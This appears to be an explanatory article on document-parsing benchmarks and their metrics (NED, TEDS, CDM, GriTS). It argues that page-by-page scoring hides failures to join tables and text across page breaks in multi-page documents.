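# Why single-task and single-page benchmarks miss failures in multi-page documents

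## Document parsing, the models that read documents and the benchmarks that score them

Document parsing converts page images into structured text, usually Markdown or HTML, with headings, paragraphs, tables and formulas marked as such and in reading order. For example, a company report might contain a thirty-row sales table that starts near the bottom of page 4, with its last twelve rows at the top of page 5. A parser could read every character on both pages correctly but output two tables, one of eighteen rows and one of twelve. If the report does not repeat the header row on page 5, the second table also lacks column names. A script that adds up the sales column of the first table returns a total for only eighteen rows, with no sign that anything is missing. Comparing the output with the original one page at a time would not reveal the error, because each page's text is correct.

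Joining a table split across two pages takes evidence from both, and some developers have added a separate step for it. The parser in *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) first checks whether the last table on one page and the first table on the next have compatible columns, then passes the rows on either side of the break to a model. *MinerU-Popo* (2026) uses a model that runs after parsing to make a similar decision.

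Document parsers usually take PDFs as input. A PDF records where to place marks on a page, but in many files it records little about which marks make up a table or a heading, and a scan contains only an image. Much of the demand for parsing comes from people who train language models. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) estimates that PDFs potentially hold trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of training text, and puts the cost of converting a million pages with its open-source parser at $190. The other main use is search and question answering. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches parsed documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. *READoc* (Li, Abulaiti and colleagues, 2024) uses Markdown as its target format partly because a program can split it into chunks,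 index it as flat text or feed it directly to a language model. If the chunks follow the headings, a wrong heading level in the parser's output puts passages under the wrong section.

### Pipeline and end-to-end parsers

A pipeline parser processes a page in separate steps. A layout model draws a box around each region and labels it as text, table, formula or figure. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the text boxes into characters, other models turn table boxes into HTML and formula boxes into LaTeX (a markup language for mathematics), and a last step puts the results in reading order. *OmniDocBench*, by Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, gives the open-source tool MinerU as an example. Pipelines are fast because their models are small and can process many regions in parallel. But early mistakes carry through to later steps. If the layout model labels a borderless table as text, for example,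 the table model never receives it.

An end-to-end parser replaces these steps with a single vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model receives the page image and writes the Markdown directly. According to *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025), this approach was rare before 2025, with Nougat and GOT-OCR 2.0 among the exceptions, and has spread widely since. Some of these models are general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, which a user steers with a written prompt, and others are trained specifically on pages and their transcriptions. Their errors differ in kind from a pipeline's because a model that generates text can write words that are not on the page or repeat one phrase endlessly. When an output fails to stop, Poznanski and colleagues gradually increase the randomness of the sampling.

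The two designs overlap. MinerU2.5, a successor to MinerU, uses one model twice, first to find the regions of a page and then to read each one. Poznanski and colleagues classify it as end-to-end, while Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) classify it as a pipeline in *MPDocBench-Parse*. It is a pipeline if we count steps rather than models.

"End-to-end" means that a model goes from image to text, not that it processes a document from first page to last. When Li and colleagues tested VLMs on whole PDFs, they gave each model one page image at a time. A model transcribing page 5 this way has no access to page 4, so a table that spans both pages comes out in two pieces, as it does from a pipeline without a joining step.

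### Single-task benchmarks and the metrics

A benchmark consists of inputs, the correct output for each (the ground truth) and a rule for scoring a system's output against it. The large document benchmarks of 2019 each tested one skill. *PubLayNet* (Zhong, Tang and Jimeno Yepes, 2019) contains more than 360,000 page images from biomedical articles. The system has to draw a box around each region and label it as text, title, list, table or figure, which it could do perfectly without recognising any letters. The score is mean average precision, which counts a predicted box as correct when the area it shares with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, passes a threshold, and averages the results over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

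PubTabNet, from the same year, tests table recognition by giving a model the image of one table, cropped from its page, and asking for that table in HTML. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, produced its 568,000 images automatically by matching article PDFs with the publishers' structured versions. They kept a crop only if the length of its text was within 10% of the structured version's, so a crop that showed the first half of a two-page table would fail the check. Other benchmarks also test one task each, such as converting formula images to LaTeX (Im2Latex-100K) or sorting shuffled words into reading order (ReadingBank). HRDoc scores only the tree of headings but takes all the pages of a document as input, so a single-task benchmark is not always limited to single pages.

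Later benchmarks took over the metrics that researchers devised or adapted for these tasks. The simplest is normalized edit distance (NED), which compares two strings of text *a* and *b*:

$$\mathrm{NED}(a,b)=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

Lev(*a*, *b*) is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Suppose the page reads "revenue 2024", which is twelve characters including the space, and the parser writes "revenu 2074". One letter is missing and one digit is wrong, so NED is 2/12, or about 0.17. An NED of zero means the two strings are identical. To make NED comparable with metrics where higher is better, Zhou and colleagues report (1 − NED) × 100, which here gives 83.3.

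An edit distance on a table's raw HTML would mix up the text of the cells with the tags around them. The older method was to count how many pairs of neighbouring non-empty cells the output got right, which misses errors that involve empty cells or cells shifted by several places. Zhong and colleagues instead proposed tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS), which treats the HTML as a tree with the table as the root, its head and body as branches, the rows below those, and the cells as leaves.

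$$\mathrm{TEDS}(T_a,T_b)=1-\frac{\mathrm{EditDist}(T_a,T_b)}{\max(|T_a|,|T_b|)}$$

Here |*T*| is the number of nodes in a tree, and EditDist is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other. Inserting or deleting a node costs 1, as does any replacement that involves a node other than a cell. Replacing one cell with another costs 1 if they span different numbers of rows or columns; otherwise the cost is the NED between their texts. (The original definition uses "similarity" here, but identical cells must cost 0, and *PubTables-v2* (2025) restates it with normalized edit distance.)

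A table with a header row and two body rows of two cells each has twelve nodes: the root, head and body, three rows and six cells. If the parser drops the last row, that counts as three deletions, one for the row and two for its cells. Misreading "12" as "17" in a remaining cell adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. TEDS is then 1 − 3.5/12, or about 0.71, usually reported as 71 out of 100. Because TEDS compares one table with one other, *PubTables-v2* handles pages and documents with several tables by first pairing true and predicted tables one to one to maximize the sum of the pair scores.

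Formulas need something else, because LaTeX offers many ways to write the same thing. *Image Over Text* (2024) gives the example of (x+y)+z = x+(y+z). One version of the code has plain brackets and another has the commands `\left(` and `\right)`. The printed formulas are identical, and yet the edit distance between the two versions is 0.571. The metric that the paper introduces, character detection matching (CDM), therefore compares pictures. It works as follows:

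1. Render both formulas with each symbol in a colour of its own, which reveals where every symbol sits.
2. Pair the symbols of the two formulas so that the total mismatch in identity, position and order is as small as possible.
3. Discard pairs whose symbols differ or whose relative positions do not fit, so that 2³ does not pass for 3².
4. Count what is left.

The count goes into this formula:

$$\mathrm{CDM}=F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

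TP (true positives) is the number of remaining pairs, FP (false positives) is the number of unpaired predicted symbols, and FN (false negatives) is the number of unpaired true symbols. A ten-symbol formula with one misread symbol has nine pairs, one false positive and one false negative, so its CDM is 18/20, or 0.9.

The right-hand side is the F1 score, which applies to anything that can be counted as found (TP), invented (FP) or missed (FN). It is the harmonic mean of precision, TP/(TP+FP), and recall, TP/(TP+FN). Zhou and colleagues use it for figures, where it equals twice the number of matched boxes divided by the total number of predicted and true boxes.

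### Single-page benchmarks

Single-page benchmarks test a parser's full output for a page rather than one isolated skill. Ouyang and colleagues grouped the pages of over 200,000 PDFs by appearance, sampled 6,000 visually different pages, and narrowed these to 981, balanced across nine document types from academic papers to handwritten notes. The parser receives each page separately as an image and outputs Markdown.

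Scoring takes three steps. First, pattern-matching rules extract tables, formulas and code from the Markdown and treat the rest as text. Second, a matching step pairs each piece with its counterpart in the ground truth. It can merge or split neighbouring paragraphs as long as this lowers the edit distance, so that a system does not lose points for where it starts a new paragraph. Third, text and reading order are scored with NED, tables with TEDS and formulas with CDM. For reading order, NED compares sequences of text blocks instead of sequences of letters. Headers, footers, page numbers, page footnotes and captions are matched but do not count towards the score, because parsers handle them too differently.

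olmOCR-Bench, which Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini (2026) describe as 1,400 challenging PDFs, has no distances at all. Its makers wrote small pass-or-fail checks for each document, on the model of the unit tests with which programmers check software, and *Infinity Parser* (2025) characterises these as machine-checkable facts about each page. There are six kinds. A given phrase must be present, or, if it belongs to a running header, absent. One sentence must come before another. A cell with a certain value must stand in the right position relative to another cell. A formula must look right after rendering. And the output must be free of long repetitions and of characters from the wrong script.

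Such checks are useful because more than one output can be correct. A figure caption that sits between two passages of an article may come before or after them in the output, but only one of these placements matches the ground truth, and edit distance penalises the other heavily. It can also give partial credit to an output that puts the caption in the middle of the running text. A check that the first passage is followed directly by the second accepts both correct placements and rejects the wrong one. However, an error that no check covers does not lower the score.

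For question answering, the single-page counterpart is DocVQA, in which a model takes a page image and a question and gives a short answer. *MMLONGBENCH-DOC* (Ma, Zang and colleagues) reports that DocVQA's documents average 1.0 pages and that none of its questions needs a second page.

### Multi-page benchmarks

A multi-page benchmark uses a whole document as input and scores the single output for it. READoc and MMLongBench-Doc date from 2024 and olmOCR-Bench from 2025, so the order here is only loosely chronological.

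READoc has 3,576 documents: 1,009 preprints from arXiv, 1,224 project descriptions from the software platform GitHub and 1,343 mixed items from the research repository Zenodo. The three groups average about 12, 7 and 15 pages. Systems must convert each complete PDF to Markdown. Li and colleagues derived the ground truth automatically from the PDFs' source files, such as LaTeX. They score text, headings, formulas, tables and reading order, and for headings they apply TEDS to the tree that the heading levels form. They join all the plain text together before comparing it, so a paragraph that a system splits in two hardly affects the text score.

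Zhou and colleagues object that ground truth of this kind does not record where a page or column break splits text or a table. Their MPDocBench-Parse contains 433 documents in English and Chinese, across 15 types, with 3,246 pages, or about 7.5 per document. Human annotators marked the boxes, the reading order and the parent of each block. They also marked 1,577 links between pieces of truncated text and 118 between pieces of truncated tables, where "truncated" means split by a page break, a column break or an inserted element, like the table on pages 4 and 5. The overall score is the unweighted average of eight scores, which cover text, tables, formulas, reading order, figures, heading hierarchy, and how well the output merges the pieces of truncated text and of truncated tables into single units.

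MMLongBench-Doc tests question answering on 135 documents that average 47.5 pages. Of its 1,082 questions, 494 need evidence from one page, 365 need evidence from several, and 223 have no answer in the document, to test whether models make one up. Models may answer at any length. A language model then reduces each response to a short answer, and fixed rules compare that with the reference. Ma and colleagues report accuracy and a form of F1 that balances answerable and unanswerable questions.

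Two benchmarks from the second half of 2026 go beyond earlier ones in different ways. *LongDocBench* (2026) scores two kinds of structure in long documents, the heading hierarchy and the relationships of tables and figures, but not the page's text. MarathonDocBench, which *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (2026) introduces, uses longer documents. It has 100 documents of 103 to 300 pages, with 205,000 annotated layout elements. A page-by-page parser drafted its structural annotations, and human annotators corrected them, including the links for text and tables that continue from one page to the next.

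## How a benchmark's coverage limits what its score can show

A benchmark's coverage is the set of inputs, tasks and error types that can change its score. The score can miss a parser's failure because no scored task measures it, no test document triggers it, or it barely changes an average over many successes.

### Weights in a composite score

Most parsing benchmarks report one overall number, a weighted sum of task scores:

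$$S=\sum_{k} w_k s_k,\qquad w_k\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k} w_k=1$$

Here *s*ₖ is the score on task *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. In MPDocBench-Parse, every *w*ₖ is 1/8. An error that changes the task scores by Δ*s*ₖ changes the overall score by

$$\Delta S=\sum_{k} w_k\,\Delta s_k$$

If every task score that the error affects has zero weight, Δ*S* is zero whether a parser makes the error on one page or on every page.

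A benchmark can report results for a task but give it no weight in the overall score, just as if it had left the task out. *MinerU2.5-Pro* introduced OmniDocBench v1.6, whose overall score averages results for text, tables and formulas but excludes reading order, which is reported separately. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.85 overall with a reading-order error of 0.165, and MinerU2.5 scores 92.98 with an error of 0.130. If reading order were a fourth equal part of the score, they would score about 90.5 and 91.5, and the gap between them would grow from 0.13 points to almost 1.

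Two benchmarks usually differ in both their tasks and their documents, so either could explain a difference in scores. *LongDocBench* tests different tasks on the same documents. Under the OmniDocBench v1.6 rules, five parsers score between 93.5 and 96.0 on its 2,582 pages. On its heading test, four of them each averaged a TEDS of only 0.51 or 0.52 out of 1. Harder documents cannot explain the low heading scores, because the pages are the same. The two scores use different scales, though, so the difference between them does not measure how much worse the parsers are at headings.

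### Scores computed page by page

Adding more tasks does not bring page breaks into the score as long as the scorer treats each page separately. Let *y*ᵢ be a parser's output for page *i*, *g*ᵢ the ground truth for that page, *m* any way of scoring one against the other, and *F* any way of combining the results:

$$S=F\big(m(y_1,g_1),\,m(y_2,g_2),\,\ldots,\,m(y_N,g_N)\big)$$

Parser A only transcribes each page. Parser B uses the same model, then joins tables and paragraphs that continue from one page to the next. Their page outputs *y*ᵢ are identical, so every *m*(*y*ᵢ, *g*ᵢ) is identical, and so is *S*. Even a better metric *m* would give both parsers the same score. B's score also would not fall if it joined things wrongly, for example by merging two unrelated tables with the same number of columns.

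The argument depends on the benchmark scoring B's output for each page before any joining. This is always the case when every test input is a single page, because B has nothing to join. But suppose B processed the whole company report with the thirty-row sales table, and someone split the joined output back into pages for scoring. Page 4 would have thirty rows where the ground truth has eighteen, and page 5 would have no table where the ground truth has twelve rows, so B would lose points even though it joined the table correctly. A page-level score can therefore ignore or penalise correct joining, but cannot reward it.

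Some parsers have features that their main benchmark cannot measure. *MonkeyOCR v1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a step for joining split tables, with separate rules for tables that repeat their header, tables that do not, and tables with a cell cut in two. Its evaluation uses OmniDocBench v1.5. The step also joins tables split between columns, which can occur on one page, but the part that handles page breaks could be removed without affecting the OmniDocBench score. *MinerU2.5-Pro* also merges tables across pages but reports its headline result on single pages. It lists continuity of content across pages as a goal for future research.

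### Missing inputs and averages

A benchmark can score the right task and still contain no input that triggers the failure. Zhou and colleagues report that most of the tables that need merging in MPDocBench-Parse cover two pages, and a smaller number cover three or four. A parser that merges tables correctly across four pages but starts a new table on the fifth would score the same as one without that limit. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* reports that text and tables cross page breaks much more often in the longer documents of MarathonDocBench than in MPDocBench-Parse. Failures that begin only after a hundred pages can't appear in shorter documents.

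Even when a benchmark includes both the task and the inputs, averaging can make a failure hard to notice. Complete failure on one of eight equally weighted tasks lowers the overall score by at most 12.5 points. In Zhou and colleagues' results, FireRed-OCR cannot extract figures and receives 0 for that task, but its overall score is 69.32, higher than the 65.66 for ChatGPT-5.2, which does extract some figures.

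Averaging within a task further reduces a failure's effect on the overall score. Of the truncated text groups in MPDocBench-Parse, 27.2% span several pages, and the rest are split within a page. The truncated-text task therefore gives text that crosses a page break a weight of 0.272 × 1/8, or 3.4%, in the overall score. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 has the lowest truncated-text error of the 19 models, at 0.147, which combines an error of 0.095 within pages and 0.286 across pages. If it made no errors on the cross-page groups, its overall score would rise from 80.8 to about 81.8.

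### From page errors to document errors

A user who converts a 200-page document may care more about whether the whole output is right than about the average page. Suppose that a parser gets 99% of pages entirely right and that errors on different pages are independent. The chance that all *n* pages of a document are right is then

$$P(\text{no page errors})=0.99^{\,n}$$

This gives 82% for 20 pages and 13% for 200 pages. The parser's page accuracy is 99% in both cases.

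The 99% here is the share of pages without any error, not a score of 99. On OmniDocBench v1.6, MinerU2.5-Pro has an average text error of 0.036. A parser could get that average by transcribing 96.4% of equally weighted pages perfectly and leaving the rest blank, or by getting 3.6% of the characters wrong on every page, in which case no page would be error-free. The calculation raises the share of error-free pages to the power *n*, so it requires a benchmark that reports that share.

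Correlated errors change the share of error-free documents, sometimes by a lot. Suppose 90% of the documents in a collection are clean digital files with errors on 0.1% of their pages, and 10% are poor scans with errors on 9.1%. If every document is 200 pages long, the overall page error rate is still 1%, but about 82% of the clean files and almost none of the scans are error-free. That makes 74% of all documents error-free, compared with 13% if each page independently had a 1% chance of an error. The average number of bad pages is still two per document, but they are concentrated in fewer documents.

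If page accuracy is 99%, the chance that a 20-page document has no errors is between 80% and 99%, depending on how the errors are spread across documents. It is 80% if no document has more than one bad page, and 99% if bad pages occur only in documents where every page is bad. For 200-page documents the range is 0% to 99%, so page accuracy alone barely narrows down the chance of an error-free document.

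Errors are likely to cluster within documents to some extent. *MinerU2.5-Pro* found that parsers with different architectures fail on the same hard samples, which suggests that errors depend heavily on the material. Pages of one document usually share fonts, layout and scan quality, so a parser that does poorly on one page will often do poorly on the next. A benchmark of single pages chosen for their visual differences is badly suited to measuring this clustering.

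Errors at page boundaries come on top of errors on pages. A 20-page document has 19 internal boundaries. If 30% of them cut through a paragraph or table and the parser never merges the pieces, the expected number of breaks is

$$0.30\times 19=5.7$$

All 20 pages could still be perfect, with a page score of 100. For a 200-page document, the expected number of cut boundaries is 59.7. Unlike the calculation for page errors, this one does not assume independence, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related. Independence matters only for the chance that a 20-page document has no cut boundaries, which would be 0.7¹⁹, or about 0.1%.

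The 30% is a round number for illustration. MPDocBench-Parse allows a rough estimate. Its 433 documents and 3,246 pages have 2,813 internal page boundaries. If the 27.2% figure also holds for its 1,577 links between pieces of text, about 429 of those links cross a page. Adding all 118 table links gives 547, or roughly one boundary in five. At that rate, a 20-page document would have about 3.7 breaks. Zhou and colleagues favoured documents with complex layouts, so the rate for ordinary documents may well be lower.

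### Content validity and construct underrepresentation

Psychologists named these problems long before anyone tested AI models. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that they first treated validity as a correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. They then added content validity, which is about whether a test samples the whole domain it is supposed to cover. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single standard to check a test against. Such an attribute is called a construct, and a test of it is valid to the extent that a pattern of evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of it.

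In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is "too narrow and fails to include important dimensions or facets of the construct". Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores depend on something other than the construct. The document parsing benchmark OmniDocBench v1.5 had the second problem, according to *MinerU2.5-Pro*, because its rules for matching outputs with the ground truth favoured certain output formats. A parser could therefore lose points for its formatting even when it read the page correctly. A benchmark that leaves out page breaks has the first problem, which can make a parser look better than it is.

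Messick argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A high OmniDocBench score is good evidence that a parser transcribes single pages accurately, but much weaker evidence that it converts whole documents accurately. The tasks in a test must also represent the domain, covering every important part of it, as well as being relevant to it. All the pages in the original OmniDocBench are relevant to document parsing, but the benchmark scores them one by one, so it doesn't test parsing across page boundaries. Messick also notes that in a total score, a student's strong performance on some algebra skills can offset weak performance on others. In the same way, FireRed-OCR's other scores offset its missing figures.

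In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks against these standards. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of their examples resembles the missing page breaks. A mathematics exam that students take without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses its questions will lack larger numbers, even though nobody decided to exclude them, so its score would not predict how a model handles them.

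Such gaps can run through a whole field. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the questions' relevant coverage, while evading human oversight and self-replication had no coverage. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes how to look for such gaps by holding a capability fixed, varying one facet of it and counting the test examples for each variant. For table recognition, the facet could be whether the table fits on one page. Rerunning a benchmark does not uncover the gap because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce its score while consistently covering too little.

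### When a narrow score predicts a broad one

A narrow benchmark can still be useful for choosing a parser. If the parsers that do best on single pages also do best on whole documents, developers can avoid annotating long documents, which for MPDocBench-Parse included getting three inspectors to agree on every document. The arguments from weights and page-level scoring do not rule this out. Scores on one skill can predict performance on an untested skill, for example if better training data improves both.

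However, a high correlation between the two overall scores would be weak evidence. Some correlation is built in, because the overall score of MPDocBench-Parse includes text, tables and formulas, the three parts of the OmniDocBench score. A fairer test would compare the OmniDocBench score with scores for what it leaves out, such as merging and headings.

Scores on tests of different skills can also correlate because some models are better overall. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as rankings from benchmarks of the same one. Tests with the same format sometimes agreed more than tests of the same concept. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)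 therefore checks both that scores on tests of one capability correlate with each other and that these correlations can be distinguished from those with tests of other capabilities.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether commonsense benchmark scores predict performance on related tasks. They ran 23 models from six families on four commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of these, and eight tasks that should draw on the same abilities. They controlled for model size, model family and performance on three tests unrelated to common sense, and fitted their predictions on five families before testing them on the sixth. The commonsense scores clearly improved predictions for two of the eight tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and one about physically plausible stories. For the other six, the results ranged from smaller gains to almost no predictive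 value, with sarcasm among the worst. The individual results are tentative because several tasks had 100 items or fewer and the study covered only six model families. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a narrow score transfers to a related task.

The equivalent check for document parsing would run many parsers on both single pages and whole documents, under the same run protocol. To pass, the page score would have to predict merging and heading scores beyond what general ability predicts, including for developers whose parsers were not used to fit the prediction. The sample would also need parsers with and without a step that joins tables across pages. If no parser had one, the page score might predict the remaining differences in merging quite well, but if one developer then added a joining step, the prediction would fail for that parser even though its page outputs had not changed.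 Zhou and colleagues found that MinerU2.5 and Youtu-Parsing score similarly on ordinary tables, at 85.87 and 84.82. On truncated tables, MinerU2.5, which explicitly merges tables from adjacent pages, scores 88.14, while Youtu-Parsing scores 63.88.

A page score also has to predict multi-page performance among the best parsers, since users choose between those. On the standard pages of OmniDocBench v1.6, the top three are within half a point of each other. One of them, GLM-OCR, is slightly ahead of PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 there but six points behind it on MPDocBench-Parse. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how many breaks a parser leaves in a document. If no parser merged content across pages, the page score could still rank them all correctly, but the best one would leave an average of 5.7 breaks in a 20-page document, at the assumed rate of 30% of page boundaries cutting through content.

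## What is lost between isolated tasks and whole pages

Even on a single page, a parser has to do work that a single-task benchmark leaves out. Suppose the sales table on page 4 sits between a paragraph and a second, smaller table. A table-recognition test like PubTabNet would start from an image of the sales table alone, so the parser wouldn't have to find the table, identify it as a table, or set its boundaries to include every row and nothing else.

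### What a cropped image supplies

According to *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), cropping removes the steps of detecting the table, separating it from its surroundings, and deciding whether neighbouring tables are one table or several. (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser.) Makers of cropped tests often try to remove these steps completely. *From Diagnosis to Correction* (2026), for example, uses two layout models to find tables on OmniDocBench pages, and GPT-5.2 helps to check that each crop is complete. Checking the crops makes sense for a test of table reading, since no model can transcribe rows outside its image, but it also filters out the bad crops that a table reader would receive in a real pipeline.

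Some errors cannot occur on a crop of a single table. *ParseBench-2* (2026) includes one in which two tables are merged and the second table's header becomes an ordinary row. In the tests for *PubTables-v2*, the model Granite-Vision 3.2 never output more than one table, so it returned too few on every page that had several. It also returned a table for 64% of the pages that had none. Tests on crops miss both failures because the correct number of tables is always one.

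Full pages can also break the output format. SmolDocling, a model with 256 million parameters, produced output that the conversion software could not parse for 16 of 7,680 crops and 958 of 7,680 pages. Its successor, GraniteDocling, had 43 such failures on crops and 35 on pages, so not all small models have this problem.

Competing content on another page can also affect a model's output. In a case study in *Dr. DocBench* (2026), the model Doubao received two pages at a time. It transcribed a borderless table correctly when the table was on the first page, but when the same table was on the second, it returned content from the first page and missed the table.

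### How a misplaced box becomes a missing table

In a pipeline parser, the table reader also works on crops, but the layout model makes them. *Parser-Oriented Structural Refinement for a Stable Layout Interface in Document Parsing* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail on crowded pages, where the layout model often proposes several overlapping boxes for one region and a filter chooses among them. The usual filter, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and discards those that overlap it too much. If the surviving box cuts off part of the table, that part is lost, and if two boxes for the same table survive, its content appears twice. The table reader receives only the surviving boxes, so it can't correct either mistake.

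The twelve-node table used earlier to explain TEDS shows the cost. If the box cuts off the last row, the reader can transcribe its image perfectly and the output will still lack three nodes, for a TEDS of 75. If there is no box, the score is 0. Let *q* be the share of tables that the layout model misses and *R* the reader's average score on the others. The average over all tables is then

$$\bar{S}=(1-q)\,R$$

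With *R* = 95 and *q* = 0.1, this is 85.5. Halving the reader's errors would add 2.25 points, while halving the number of missed tables would add 4.75. Even a perfect reader would get only 90.

A separate layout test may not reveal the problem, depending on what it counts as a miss. *LED Benchmark* (2025) counts a region as missing only if no predicted box has an overlap of at least 0.1 with it (shared area divided by combined area). A box around the top fifth of a table has an overlap of 0.2, so the table doesn't count as missing even though the box leaves out most of its rows. The text score reflects the loss but doesn't show its cause. *MOTe error* (2026) uses a limerick to show that bad boxes produce character errors even when the text recogniser correctly transcribes everything it receives. Overlapping boxes, for instance, insert extra characters.

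Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect can be large. DocLayout-YOLO, the layout model that MinerU uses, had a mean average precision of 64.6 on academic papers and 9.5 on handwritten notes. MinerU's text error on full pages was 0.025 for papers and 0.984 for notes, so it recovered almost none of the notes. But handwriting is also harder to read than print, and these figures do not show how much of the error came from layout detection.

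Swapping the layout boxes between two versions of a page separates layout errors from text-recognition errors. In an experiment on deliberately altered pages, *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* (2026) reports a text error of 0.07 with good boxes on altered pages and 0.84 with bad boxes on clean pages. Almost all of the added error there came from the layout step, though ordinary scans may behave differently.

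*Creating a Historical Migration Dataset from Finnish Church Records, 1800-1920* (2025) gives an example without any deliberate damage. The paper evaluates the parts of its pipeline separately and then compares the whole output with manual annotations. The pipeline missed one or both of the two tables in 15 images. Excluding 16 images where it split a double-page table in two, the pipeline produced 2,411 rows, compared with 2,648 in the annotations. The net shortfall is 9%, but more rows may have been lost, because the pipeline also detected some empty rows that did not exist.

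End-to-end parsers have no separate layout step but can still skip tables. *Benchmarking PDF Parsers on Table Extraction with LLM-based Semantic Evaluation* (Horn and Keuper, 2026) tested 21 parsers on 100 synthetic pages containing 451 tables. A language model graded each extracted table from 0 to 10. In a separate check on 518 tables, its grades correlated at 0.93 with human ratings, compared with 0.68 for TEDS.

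Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.02 because it often omitted tables entirely but extracted the others almost perfectly. Its average was nearly the same for simple tables (6.94) and complex ones (7.01), whereas DeepSeek-OCR's fell from 7.45 to 4.20. This suggests that Sonnet mainly failed by omitting tables rather than misreading them. It would probably have scored close to perfect on a test of cropped tables.

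### The same systems on crops and on full pages

OmniDocBench has separate tests for cropped elements and full pages, and five systems have text scores on both. The table shows their normalized edit distances on English text, where lower is better.

| System | Cropped text blocks | Full pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.020 | 0.144 |
| Mathpix | 0.033 | 0.105 |
| GOT-OCR | 0.041 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 0.072 | 0.096 |
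| InternVL2-76B | 0.074 | 0.353 |

All five systems make more errors on full English pages than on cropped English text, but the increase varies enough to change their ranking. GPT-4o drops from first to third, and Qwen2-VL-72B rises from fourth to first. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is only 0.3, though five systems are too few for a reliable estimate.

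Ouyang and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to dense pages, where VLMs reach the limits of their image resolution and output length. A crop of one paragraph doesn't test either limit. On newspapers, GPT-4o's text error was 0.751, compared with 0.171 for the MinerU pipeline, which processes regions separately.

GOT-OCR was the only system tested on both cropped tables and full pages. Its TEDS fell from 72.2 on cropped tables to 53.2 on full pages for English, and from 75.5 to 47.2 for Chinese. Qwen2-VL-72B, however, did better on full pages of Chinese text, with a text error of 0.218 compared with 0.274 on cropped text. The surrounding text may have helped, but the two tests also score different units, so the cause is unclear. All these systems date from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since.

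### Crops, pages and documents in PubTables-v2

PubTables-v2 extends an earlier dataset, whose table-reading task used only crops, to three scopes: 136,000 cropped tables, 468,000 single pages and 9,172 full documents, all from biomedical articles. Its main metric is grid table similarity (GriTS), which aligns the rows and columns of the predicted table *B* with those of the true table *A* and compares the aligned cells:

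$$\mathrm{GriTS}(A,B)=\frac{2\sum_{i,j} f(\tilde{A}_{ij},\tilde{B}_{ij})}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of cells, the tildes mark the aligned parts, and *f* is the similarity of two cells, from 0 to 1. The scores below use text similarity for *f* and pool all cells in a collection, so a long table counts more than a short one.

| Model | Crops | Single pages | Full documents |
|---|---|---|---|
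| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.924 | 0.942 | 0.931 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.878 | 0.910 | 0.885 |
| dots.ocr | 0.801 | 0.899 | 0.577 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 0.743 | 0.839 | 0.453 |
| Granite-Vision 3.2 | 0.754 | 0.748 | 0.338 |

Most models do better on pages than on crops, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the OmniDocBench results, because the crops and pages contain different tables. The cropped collection contains only tables with at least 30 rows or at least 12 columns, and its median table has 33 rows, compared with 9 on the single pages. Comparing the first two columns of results therefore can't show how much worse a model does when it has to find the table itself.

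A fall in score from crops to pages is more informative, because the tables on the pages are easier. Qwen2.5-VL-3B drops from 0.531 on crops to 0.380 on pages. On pages with exactly one unsplit table, it outputs the right number of tables only 36% of the time.

The three large models score about the same on whole documents as on single pages, while dots.ocr loses about a third of its score. It processed each page separately, and every document in the collection has at least one table that continues on another page or in another column. Adding a step that joins the parts of these tables raised its score to 0.750. The large models received all the pages at once, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing the whole document from that of being a stronger model.

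Which kind of system scores best also depends on the scope of the test. TATR, a 28-million-parameter table reader trained on these crops, scores 0.980 on them when it takes the text from the PDF file, 0.056 above Gemini 3.1 Pro. On full documents, Gemini scores 0.354 above dots.ocr, the best of the small models without the joining step. TATR is not in that comparison because it needs another model to find the tables first.

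### Whether one long-context task predicts the others

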